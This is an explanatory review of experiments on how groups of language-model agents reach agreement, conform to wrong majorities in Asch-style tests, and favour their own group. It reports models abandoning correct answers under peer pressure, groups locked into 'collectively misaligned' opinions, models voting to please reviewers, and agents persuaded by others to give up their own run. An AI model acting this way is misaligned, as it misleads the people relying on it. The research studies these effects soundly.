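A majority force (β) above 1 produces a lasting majority, but not necessarily a unanimous one. With β = 1.5, the lead stops growing at about 0.86, with 93% of agents on one side. In a group of 50, that leaves three or four dissenters at any moment, though not always the same ones.

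A group reaches unanimity only when all the dissenters join the majority at the same time. When β is fairly large and nearly everyone agrees, an agent picks the minority option with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of *N* agents has about $N e^{-2\beta}$ dissenters. This number is one when β is half the natural logarithm of *N*, and De Marzo and colleagues derive roughly this threshold from the size of the random fluctuations. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time needed to reach unanimity grows only logarithmically with group size above the threshold, but exponentially below it. In practice, a large group below the threshold never reaches unanimity.

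Large groups therefore need a stronger majority force, yet for most of the models the force got weaker as the group grew. The critical group size is the size at which the force falls to the threshold. The team estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. These figures are rough. To measure the time to agree, the team ran GPT-4 Turbo only three times with 500 agents and once with 1,000.

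In another simulation, the team started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents. Whenever a group had not agreed after ten time units, the program divided it into its two camps and ran each separately. Smaller groups, including one of 25, agreed and stayed whole. The program made all the splits, and the agents had no way to leave a group, although Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, writes that large groups "split into smaller factions".

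### Newer models and a disputed cause

These models are about as old as those in the first naming game experiments. In July 2026, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) measured the majority force again with the original prompt and some newer models. Its limits mark where β falls to 1 and the group loses any lasting majority, which is a looser standard than the unanimity used for the earlier limits.

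| Model | Limit for unanimity (De Marzo and colleagues) | Limit for a lasting majority (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | about 30 (Llama 3) | about 1,600 (Llama 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none found up to 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | none |
| GLM-5.2 | not tested | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | none |

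How many DeepSeek agents can agree depends heavily on the standard used. DeepSeek's majority force stayed at about 1.9 whatever the group size, so a majority of about 97% should last in a group of any size, but that force is enough for unanimity only up to about 45 agents. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even weak majorities almost perfectly at every size tested, so they should meet the stricter standard of unanimity too.

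The two studies disagree about why older models have a limit. De Marzo and colleagues asked the models which of two letters was more frequent in a sequence. With 501 letters and a nearly even split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, although it hardly followed majorities even in small groups. The team attributed the limit to the social nature of the prompt, not to poor counting. Itkin gave GPT-4o the tally along with the list. The model's majority force then stopped falling as groups grew, so Itkin attributed the limit to the difficulty of reading a long list.

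However, Itkin also found that GPT-4o did not get worse with longer lists when asked only which opinion was more common. Together, the results suggest that GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list but doesn't reliably do so when asked which opinion it wants to support. A tally makes that step unnecessary and may also draw its attention to the majority. Adding a one-sentence tally removed GPT-4o's limit, so the critical group size depends on both the model and how the others' choices are presented.

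### The comparison with Dunbar's number

The British anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that people can maintain stable relationships with about 150 others. He extrapolated from primate species, which tend to live in larger groups when they have a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain). De Marzo and colleagues use about 200 as the critical group size for humans and plot it beside the models' critical group sizes. The University of Konstanz's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, goes further by giving AI its own Dunbar number of about 1,000.

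The two numbers measure different things. As *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* explains, Dunbar's hypothesis concerns how many meaningful relationships one person can have. The agents have no relationships, and each one reads a list and answers. A fair comparison would require showing people the same list and asking them to pick k or z, which the study did not do. People who saw a running count could presumably follow a majority in a group of a million as easily as in a group of a hundred.

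The human figure is also uncertain. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the extrapolation with several datasets and methods. Their average estimates ranged from 16 to 109, with 95% confidence intervals as wide as 4 to 520, and they concluded that naming any one number is futile. The later paper *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* still gives about 150, citing the sizes of villages, businesses and personal networks. Even if that is right, it is evidence for a limit on relationships and only weak evidence of how many people can settle on the same arbitrary letter.

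### What the design leaves out

De Marzo told Dolan that the bare design measures "conformity in its purest form", and that goals or rewards would probably make agreement easier. That is plausible for shared goals but less so for competing ones. An agent in this design has no memory, no stake and no view of its own, so it has little besides the list to base its choice on. A high majority force therefore does not show that an agent would give up an opinion it had reasons for. Later experiments test that with questions that have a known right answer and a majority that gives a wrong one. The shared letter is also hardly a convention, because an agent gains nothing by matching the others.

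Every agent in the study also sees everyone else, whereas *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) gave agents only a local view. Each agent, running the small model Mistral 7B, learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and decided whether to share it too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, the agent did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A formula based only on the share of contacts, which was 20% in both cases, would have predicted the same behaviour. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were often wrong about how far a post would spread, especially on networks where some agents had many more contacts than others.

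All the agents in each of De Marzo's groups also ran the same model. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), groups combined 12 agents of a larger model with 12 of a smaller one from the same family, and the larger model's choice usually won, in 67% of runs for GPT-5 and 81% for Claude 5. In groups that mixed three models of similar size from different families, no model had such a clear advantage. A single majority force for the whole group would not capture these differences in influence, because it gives every agent's choice the same weight.

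Finally, the agents in these experiments can't talk to each other. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) reports on more than 10,000 communities whose agents exchanged messages and revised their opinions. A related model based on the physics of magnets predicted the changes well, but it needed ties of different strengths between agents, including some that pushed their opinions apart. Discussion made groups more accurate on mathematics questions, where agents with the correct answer had the most influence. On political statements, it often moved groups to the right.

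### Groups that stay on the side they do not favour

De Marzo told ScienceAlert that individually aligned agents can settle into "stable, collectively misaligned states" through conformity alone. The evidence comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of opinions, from "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" to "pizza" and "pasta", and tested nine newer models, including GPT-5 mini and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because agents now had preferences, the formula needed a second number:

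$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\right\}$$

The bias *h* works like an extra lead for the opinion the model favours. In a magnet, it corresponds to an external magnetic field.

Conformity and bias can pull in opposite directions. Suppose β is 2 and 95% of a group supports the opinion that its members do not favour, so *m* is −0.9. If *h* is 0.1, the average lead after everyone chooses again is tanh(−1.6), or about −0.92, so the unfavoured majority holds. If *h* is 0.4, the lead weakens to −0.76 and keeps weakening until the favoured opinion wins. An unfavoured majority can last only if β is above 1 and the size of *h* is below

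$$h_c = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{arctanh}\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\beta}}$$

which is about 0.27 when β is 2. A stronger majority force raises this limit, so groups that follow majorities more closely can get stuck on opinions their members like even less.

Groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided. When 35 of the 50 started on "biological sex classification", some runs ended on that opinion, and when 45 started there, nearly all runs did. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels returned to renewable energy from any starting split. According to the fitted values, groups can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The team checked the formula on 20 pairs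 for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents on the unfavoured side. The formula's limit separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the favoured one.

The results are good evidence that conformity can keep a group on the side its members do not favour, but weaker evidence that conformity moves a group to that side, because the researchers chose the starting majorities. "Misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opposite opinion from the one it would reach from an even start, whether or not that opinion is harmful. Dolan's description of stances that oppose the models' "built-in safety training" goes further than this measure supports. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning or kept it to a minimum, and told agents to reply with only an opinion. Agents that could think first, or argue, might resist a majority more often.

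Contrary to the earlier study, the majority force held steady or rose slightly in three of the newer models as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. This result and Itkin's measurements suggest that mainly older models conform less in large groups. If so, larger groups may reach agreement more easily than the earlier study implied, but may also find it harder to abandon an opinion their members do not favour.

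The team also added a block of committed agents, as in the naming game experiments, and later removed it. The remaining agents then kept the new opinion in the gender example but returned to their old one on renewable energy. They could not remember the block, and the program drew new names for them at every step, so each answer in effect came from a new member. The opinion passed from one answer to the next through the list of current choices, so resetting that list to an even split would have erased it.

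## Why one agent gives way to others: conformity tests

In the 1950s, psychologists began testing whether people will abandon a correct answer because others give a wrong one. Researchers have since adapted the test for language models.

### Asch's lines

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, described an experiment in which groups of seven to nine male students compared the lengths of lines. One card showed a single line and another showed three, one that matched it and two that were off by at least three quarters of an inch. Each student said aloud which line matched. All but one of the students were secretly helping Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student, who answered near the end, had to contradict the others or say something he could see was false.

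People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. When 123 students faced a majority that gave the wrong answer, they went along with it 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave way, while some did on nearly every round. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people and found an error rate of 33%.

Asch doubted the older idea, from Le Bon and Tarde, that people accept others' opinions uncritically, and his interviews gave him some reason to. Some of the students who yielded had decided that the others were right. Others suspected that the majority were copying the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. Still others thought the disagreement revealed a defect in themselves and tried to hide it.

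A single opponent had little effect (3.6% errors), two had more (13.6%) and three had nearly the full effect (31.8%). Majorities of up to 15 had little further effect. Having an ally mattered much more, and students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answers. Even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority reduced errors to 9%. If an ally joined the majority after six rounds, the student yielded about as often as students who had never had one. If the ally left for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less.

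### Two reasons to go along

Also in 1955, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* separated two kinds of influence that Asch's experiment mixes. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality, as when a visitor follows the crowd off a station platform, assuming the others know where the exit is. Normative influence leads people to do what others expect of them, as when a guest praises a dull dinner because everyone else has done so.

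Deutsch and Gerard ran Asch's test on 101 students in several versions. Students who sat face to face with three of the experimenters' helpers made 7.1 errors on average in the majority's direction. Students in separate cubicles, who pressed buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights, made 5.9. A third set of students, also in cubicles, made 12.5 errors after the experimenters told them that they were a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets.

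The last result is surprising because a student who copied a wrong answer made the group less likely to win. But 7 of those 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, and none of the students in the ordinary cubicles did. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that membership had added normative influence, since both sets of students had the same reasons to trust the others' eyesight. The result fits the later finding that people follow a group most closely when they think of themselves as members and cannot see one another. When Franzen and Mader instead paid people individually for correct answers, the error rate fell to 25%.

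Students conformed less when they wrote down an answer before hearing the others'. Their average errors fell to below three, even when they knew that nobody would collect the paper. The effect was weaker when they wrote on a toy pad and wiped it clean after each round.

### The visual test on language models

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, gave a version of Asch's test to 12 open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The model sees an image with a reference line and two other lines, and must say which of the two matches it. In two other tasks, it matches colours or numbers of dots. The prompt also lists answers supposedly given by other "participants", and the model replies with a single letter.

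Dolan wrote in August 2026 that the models answered correctly 100% of the time in isolation. This was because the researchers kept only images on which the model was certain of the right answer. Any errors under pressure must therefore come from the added text, but the perfect score doesn't show that the models see well. Two of the smaller models could not meet that standard on lines or dots, so the researchers left them out of those tasks.

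The models became more likely to give the wrong answer as the number of wrong answers in the prompt rose towards ten, and some became almost certain to give it. For a few of the larger models, the effect levelled off after three or four wrong answers, as it does in people. Here too, breaking the majority's unanimity reduced conformity. The models yielded much less when a fifth of the listed answers were right, and hardly at all when half were. They yielded more when the comparisons were harder.

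The others' apparent standing also mattered. Models yielded more to "scientists", "policemen" and "judges" than to plain "participants", and less to "kids" and "chatbots". Since the members of an agent group are all chatbots of a kind, tests with unspecified participants may overstate how far agents would follow one another. Models also yielded less to answers described as coming from far away or from some time ago, and more to members of their own group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) also examines this kind of dependence.

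### Wrong answers to factual questions

In the largest test, Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 open models answer written questions alone and then again after reading what other models had supposedly answered. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, GPQA, which has hard science questions in the same format, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering any options. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct answer for its peers' wrong one.

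| What the model read | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who sound certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

An ally helped these models far less than it helped Asch's students. It cut yielding by about a third on MMLU and by less than a quarter on SimpleQA, whereas students with an ally made three quarters fewer errors. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the models' benefit to the answer the ally gives rather than to the break in unanimity. People seem to benefit simply from having someone else disagree.

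Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model can drop without losing knowledge. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that a model had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. When four peers gave wrong answers, models still dropped 14.7% of these correct answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

Models varied widely around these averages, from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU. More accurate models yielded less on the two multiple-choice tests, but larger models did not. Bellina and colleagues found that confidence did not consistently help a model resist, but they measured confidence only on images that the model always got right. In both studies, models yielded more on harder questions.

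Evidence is mixed on whether a larger majority makes an agent more likely to conform. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) examined the size of the majority and the length of the interaction, and found that increasing either may increase yielding, according to *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026). But *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten other participants often had no more effect than five. All the models it tested conformed, but mainly to answers close to their own, and they hardly moved towards distant ones. A series of small, plausible steps might therefore shift such a model more than a large crowd would.

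### Do the others matter, or only the text?

When a model sees several peers give the same wrong answer, the repetition alone might be enough to change its answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this by removing the peers. Six small open models answered a question and then read six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, with no indication of who was speaking. The models dropped 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check.

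Attributing each line to a numbered person lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing the lines to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Lines labeled in the prompt as part of a corrupted log had about the same effect as lines with no source. Repeating one line could be more persuasive than having several speakers each say it once.

These models had at most 9 billion parameters and changed their answers easily. Even when all six lines gave the right answer, they abandoned a quarter of their initially correct answers. The exact figures may therefore not apply to stronger models. A model may also treat the unsigned lines as written by somebody. Still, the experiment shows that a high rate of yielding is not by itself evidence of deference to a group.

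It also suggests that an unsigned claim in a shared record can sway agents about as much as a signed one, and that one agent posting the same claim six times may have the effect of a majority.

### Yielding when others are watching

Psychologists often separate normative from informational conformity by comparing public answers with private ones, since nobody can disapprove of an answer they never see. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* describes two weaknesses of the usual method. Different people take part in the two conditions, and those who answer privately do so while everyone else still answers aloud. Researchers can test the same language model in both conditions, using two prompts that differ in one sentence.

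Bito and colleagues did this with a question that has no right answer. The prompt places the model in a meeting of 20 that must vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It gives the model a private preference for one fruit and reports that a few others, whom it has asked informally, all prefer the other. The researchers then varied four things:

- whether the ballot was named, so that everyone would see the model's vote, or secret
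- whether the vote would count in the model's performance review
- whether the others were regular teammates or people it would never work with again
- whether the others had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting

The first three changes should affect normative conformity, while the last gives the model a reason to think that the others know better. The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 120 answers per condition. A named ballot increased yielding in four of the six models. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but yielded much more when the vote counted in its review. Four other models also yielded more when the vote counted in their review, to varying degrees. Continuing ties increased yielding in four models, and better-informed peers increased it in five. The smaller Llama model did not respond to any of the changes.

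These prompts mentioned no reward for agreeing, but the models behaved as if colleagues and reviewers would prefer agreement, perhaps because people in their training text so often prefer it. Bellina and colleagues found a similar effect in their visual test, where most models yielded more when told that the other participants would see their answer. They used 100 pairs of differently worded prompts, so the effect probably does not depend on particular wording.

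Bito and colleagues also recorded how the larger Llama model's internal activity changed when they made the ballot public and when they gave the peers extra information. In the model's earlier layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. This might mean that the two kinds of conformity work differently inside the model, but the prompts also contained different sentences, which would produce some difference anyway.

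### How a green shirt became a sign of status

In another experiment, the prompt began with a record of two past meetings. In both, agent 57 spoke first, several others said they agreed, and its proposal won by a wide margin. When agent 57 then supported the fruit the model did not prefer, four of the six models gave way more often than to a speaker with no such record.

The researchers then added that agent 57 had worn a green shirt. Agent 38, which had not appeared in either meeting, argued for the other fruit. In one version it wore green, and in the other it wore yellow, the colour of a less influential participant. Three models yielded more to agent 38 when it wore green, one yielded more when it wore yellow, and two never yielded.

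The sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway's status construction theory describes a similar process in people. Those who repeatedly see members of a category take the lead may come to treat the category itself as a sign of competence. The result with the shirts is too mixed to show that models do this in general. Where they do, an agent could gain influence by copying a superficial feature of a respected agent, such as the format of its messages.

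### Conformity that no community maintains

*In Search of Machine Normativity*, from November 2026, sets three criteria for whether a model's conformity amounts to a norm. First, a community must have a regularity. Second, its members must maintain that regularity, which requires that they can affect one another, that each acts as if it has something at stake, and that others can reward or punish it by affecting that stake. Third, similar communities must be able to settle on different regularities.

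Animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the only water source fail the second criterion, because none of them needs to react to the others. High-speed traders fail the third because, although they respond to one another, every market of this kind ends up in the same race for the fastest connection.

The paper applies the criteria to an Asch-type experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which a model reads several participants' wrong answers and then gives its own. The possible norm is to agree with the group. The model's behaviour is regular enough, but its "peers" are lines of text that cannot react to what it does. People have long maintained conformity through approval and ridicule, and the model learned the pattern from their writing. The paper calls this an "emulated regularity". A child may also copy a custom that nobody enforces any more, but the child belongs to the community that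 once enforced it and could do so again.

This is convincing for experiments in which one model reads a script but, as the paper accepts, it leaves open what happens in a real group. If models behave as though approval matters, as Bito and colleagues' models did, then agents could influence one another through criticism, and a norm could form. To check, researchers could replay a group's log with the means of reward and punishment removed and see whether agents still follow the rule. They would have to look at what agents do, because an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

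Two rival explanations don't assume that models have learned to seek approval. The first is that models treat other answers as evidence. That would explain why they yield more on hard questions, why short reasons persuade them more than expressions of certainty, and why a retrieved document sways them as much as a panel of experts. Yielding can also be sensible. A model can't identify which of its answers are right, and if it usually gets only a third of such questions right, four independent peers who agree on another answer are probably correct. But four instances of one model are not independent, and six copies of the same line should not count as separate evidence.

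The other explanation is that companies have trained models to be agreeable. Rewarding models for responses that people prefer is one known cause of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, models trained to follow instructions conformed less than versions without that training, and the difference was large for Gemma 2 and Llama 3. This counts against agreeableness as the main cause, at least in those older models. However, agreeing with a user may differ from agreeing with other agents.

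Agents probably give way on factual questions mostly because they treat other agents' answers as evidence. That doesn't explain why making a ballot public would change a model's vote, so some models seem to have a normative tendency to conform as well. The strength of this tendency varies widely, and nobody has shown that it involves anything like a fear of rejection.

### What reduces yielding, and at what cost

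Writing down an answer first helped people resist conformity, but it may not help models much. In Hu and Qu's experiment, the model had its own first answer in context when it read the six wrong lines, and it still gave way two-thirds of the time. Hu and Qu did not test the model without a first answer, so it is unclear whether having one helped.

Hussain and Nielbo compared six other remedies, including a stronger persona, a prompt to reflect, and an instruction to change an answer only for a reason the model could state. They measured resistance, which is how often models kept a correct answer when their peers were wrong, and receptivity, which is how often models corrected a wrong answer when their peers were right. Earlier studies had mostly measured resistance, on which a model that always ignored its peers would score perfectly.

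Five of the six remedies raised resistance but lowered receptivity. On MMLU, the reflection prompt raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. These remedies made models answer immediately, so they could only change how much weight a model gave its first answer relative to its peers' answer. A group of agents that used them would be harder to mislead but worse at catching one another's mistakes.

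Having the model work through the question before answering was the exception. On MMLU subjects where models could reliably derive the answer, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it had the same trade-off as the other remedies. Working through a question lets a model check a calculation but gives it no new evidence about an obscure date.

Most experiments in this field ask for an immediate answer, sometimes a single letter, so they may overstate how easily a reasoning agent would give way on a question it can work out. They are less informative about choices that calculation can't settle, such as whether an agent should give up its own run, as some agents on OpenAI's message board did after others persuaded them.

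## Whether agents take sides: experiments with group labels

Most conformity tests give an agent a single group to agree or disagree with. In practice, groups of agents may divide into teams or mix models from several companies, and an agent might then favour its own side. Psychologists have a standard test for this favouritism in people, which researchers have recently adapted for language models.

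### Tajfel's schoolboys

Around 1970 Henri Tajfel, whose work led to the social identity account of crowds, set out to find how little it takes for people to favour their own group. He and his colleagues showed boys aged 14 and 15 paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, or asked them to guess how many dots were on a screen. They then told each boy privately which group his answers had put him in, but they had actually assigned the groups at random, as Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect*. The boys didn't know who else was in their group, and the groups had no history with each other. Each boy then divided rewards between other boys, but never gave any to himself.

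*Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Blank, 2003) includes one of the grids researchers use for this task. The participant picks one of 13 columns, six of which are shown here.

| Recipient | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of own group | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Member of other group | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

The last column gives both recipients the most points, but the outsider gets six more than the member of the participant's own group. The first column gives the participant's group its biggest lead, but its member gets 12 fewer points than in the last column. Lumen Learning's psychology textbook says that a boy might choose 8 points for his own group's member and 3 for the outsider, although he could have given each of them 13.

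However, many people are fair, and Blank notes that the equal split is often the most common choice. In Blank's own experiment with 32 people, about half mainly aimed for fairness and seven mainly maximised their group's lead, a difference that an average would hide.

Tajfel first thought the boys were following a general norm of competing on behalf of one's group. He later dropped this explanation because it predicted little, and argued that people want their group to compare well with others because their self-esteem partly depends on it. Norms still matter, though. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that people favour their group more when researchers first prime them with loyalty or competition, and less when they emphasise equality. The experiments on AI agents raise the same question of whether the agents follow a norm or identify with their group.

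### When giving points away has a cost

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) and other early studies found that arbitrary labels affect how language models share resources. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, argues that these results depended on using a task in which the agent lost nothing by favouring one side. Tajfel had designed his task that way to exclude self-interest.

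Chen put eight agents at a time into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent split ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The program recorded each split in the logs of the agents involved, so each agent ended with about thirty entries showing who had given what to whom. Chen then gave the agents separate one-off decisions, with or without the log and with or without visible labels. Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the number it gives to the outsider.

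The agent had to give away all ten points in the costless version, but could keep some or all of them in the costly version. Chen ran both on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, including several from 2026. The table shows how much favouritism a label alone produced and how much the ten rounds of history added.

| Model | Label alone, costless | Label alone, costly | Added by history, costless | Added by history, costly |
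|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When GPT-5.6 Terra lost nothing by giving, it gave nearly everything to its own group because of the label, so history had almost no further effect. When it could keep points, the label had much less effect and history had much more. In most models, the effect of history grew with the number of rounds played and extended to strangers who had a group's label but had never taken part.

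These figures probably understate the label's importance. In the version where agents could keep points for themselves, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a history. With a history, nearly all the models kept at most 2.8. An agent that keeps eight points can't favour anyone by more than two, so some of the change reflects how much agents gave away rather than how unevenly they shared it. The agents in these runs also made their own history, so if the label tilted the first few splits, they would have had a pattern to copy in later rounds.

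The effect of history also depended on the prompt's wording for the smaller and mid-sized models. The effect disappeared in GPT-4.1 mini when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose. Chen therefore makes the strong form of the claim only for nine of the stronger models.

### When an agent's own group favours outsiders

To find out what agents learned from their history, Chen replaced the real log with four invented ones. In the first, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone split the points evenly. In the third, the "counter-norm" log, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, groups again favoured themselves, except that the member of its own group the agent now had to judge had been stingy towards it, and the outsider had been generous.

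The table shows the favouritism in the costly version. A negative number means the agent gave more to the outsider. Chen hid the labels when the agents made their decisions, but they could still recognise the candidates' names from the log.

| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
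| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.7 | −5.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | −5.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.4 | −6.3 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.0 | −5.2 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.6 | −5.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | −8.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.8 | −8.7 | −8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6 | −8.0 | −7.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
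| o3 | 7.1 | −7.2 | −7.5 |
| o4-mini | 5.8 | −4.7 | −4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

After the log of even splits, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points for every model. After the counter-norm log, every model favoured the outsider, most of them about as strongly as they had favoured their own side after the first log. This counts against the objection that such agents merely repeat findings from their training data, since the textbook finding is that people favour their own group. However, the agents may have learned from training to continue whatever pattern they see.

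When GPT-6 Astra played the rounds itself, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies and seemed indifferent to groups. The tests with invented logs show that it does respond to what others do. Its groups stayed fair because every agent began with an even split and then saw only even splits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way.

Only Claude Opus 5.5 responded markedly differently to generous and self-favouring groups. It followed its group's example when the group was generous to outsiders (−3.2) but hardly at all when the group favoured itself (0.8). Chen suggests that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, which limits how far it conforms. If so, generosity to outsiders would spread more readily than favouritism among such agents. The result comes from only eight societies per condition.

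### Following a norm and identifying with a group

A tourist who takes off her shoes at a temple follows the worshippers' norm without thinking of herself as one of them, while a worshipper does so partly because he sees himself as a member. Because they both do the same thing, an observer can't tell from their behaviour who identifies with the group.

Chen concludes that the agents follow the behaviour they have seen. They favoured their own group when they had seen its members favour each other, and stopped doing so or favoured the other group when they had seen something else. When Chen hid the group labels and also gave the candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, so the agents had been recognising individuals. In some earlier work, favouritism that continued after researchers hid the labels had looked like a lasting bias.

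These results are good evidence against a fixed loyalty to whatever group an agent is placed in. They are weaker evidence against identification because, under the social identity account, people who identify with a group adopt its norms, including generous ones. A devoted member of a charity, for example, may give mostly to outsiders. Agents that copied their group's generosity could therefore be conforming to the group, identifying with it, or both.

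Some agents may also have been repaying individuals. In the fourth log, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, against the group's general pattern. When Chen offered agents a free move to another group, few accepted, and those who stayed in the poorest group typically said it was because fellow members had returned their support. This motive can't directly explain why agents favoured strangers who shared their label, but agents may have expected those strangers to be generous too.

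In another experiment, two members of the agent's own group excluded or robbed it for five rounds while the others went along. On questionnaires, all 15 OpenAI models then reported identifying less with their own group than with the other. In 14 of the 15, identification with the group was restored more by the rest of the group publicly reprimanding the culprits than by an apology or the return of the points. Chen takes this as support for conformity, since a reprimand shows what the group approves of. But it also shows the victim that the group still treats it as a member, which should matter to an agent that identifies with the group.

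The reprimand also involves a norm in the full sense, because members object to a breach. So does an experiment in which a group member was caught cheating. With 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, nearly all agents gave up a point to disavow the cheat publicly. The invented logs, by contrast, contain patterns of giving but no criticism of anyone who breaks them.

Contrary to one of Chen's predictions, agents did not become more generous to the group as a whole after a member won a prize and shared it with the group. Chen's explanation is that one act changes an individual's reputation, but agents infer a norm only from repeated behaviour. This is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

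### Whose wrong answer an agent follows

Experiments can look for identification by keeping the group's behaviour the same and changing only who belongs to it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* did this in September 2026 with an Asch-type test on 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A model first answered a question correctly alone, then saw seven participants give the same wrong answer. One sentence in the prompt told the model which group it was in, and each answer carried a group label. The labels were either "Group Blue" and "Group Green", AI and human, or the model's own family and GPT.

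Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows how often they did so with labels.

| Groups | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The models trusted their own kind only slightly more than unlabelled participants. Labelling participants as outsiders lowered the models' trust by a larger amount, except when the outsiders were human. People react more strongly to group labels. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, participants conformed 32% of the time without labels, 58% with their own group and 8% with another.

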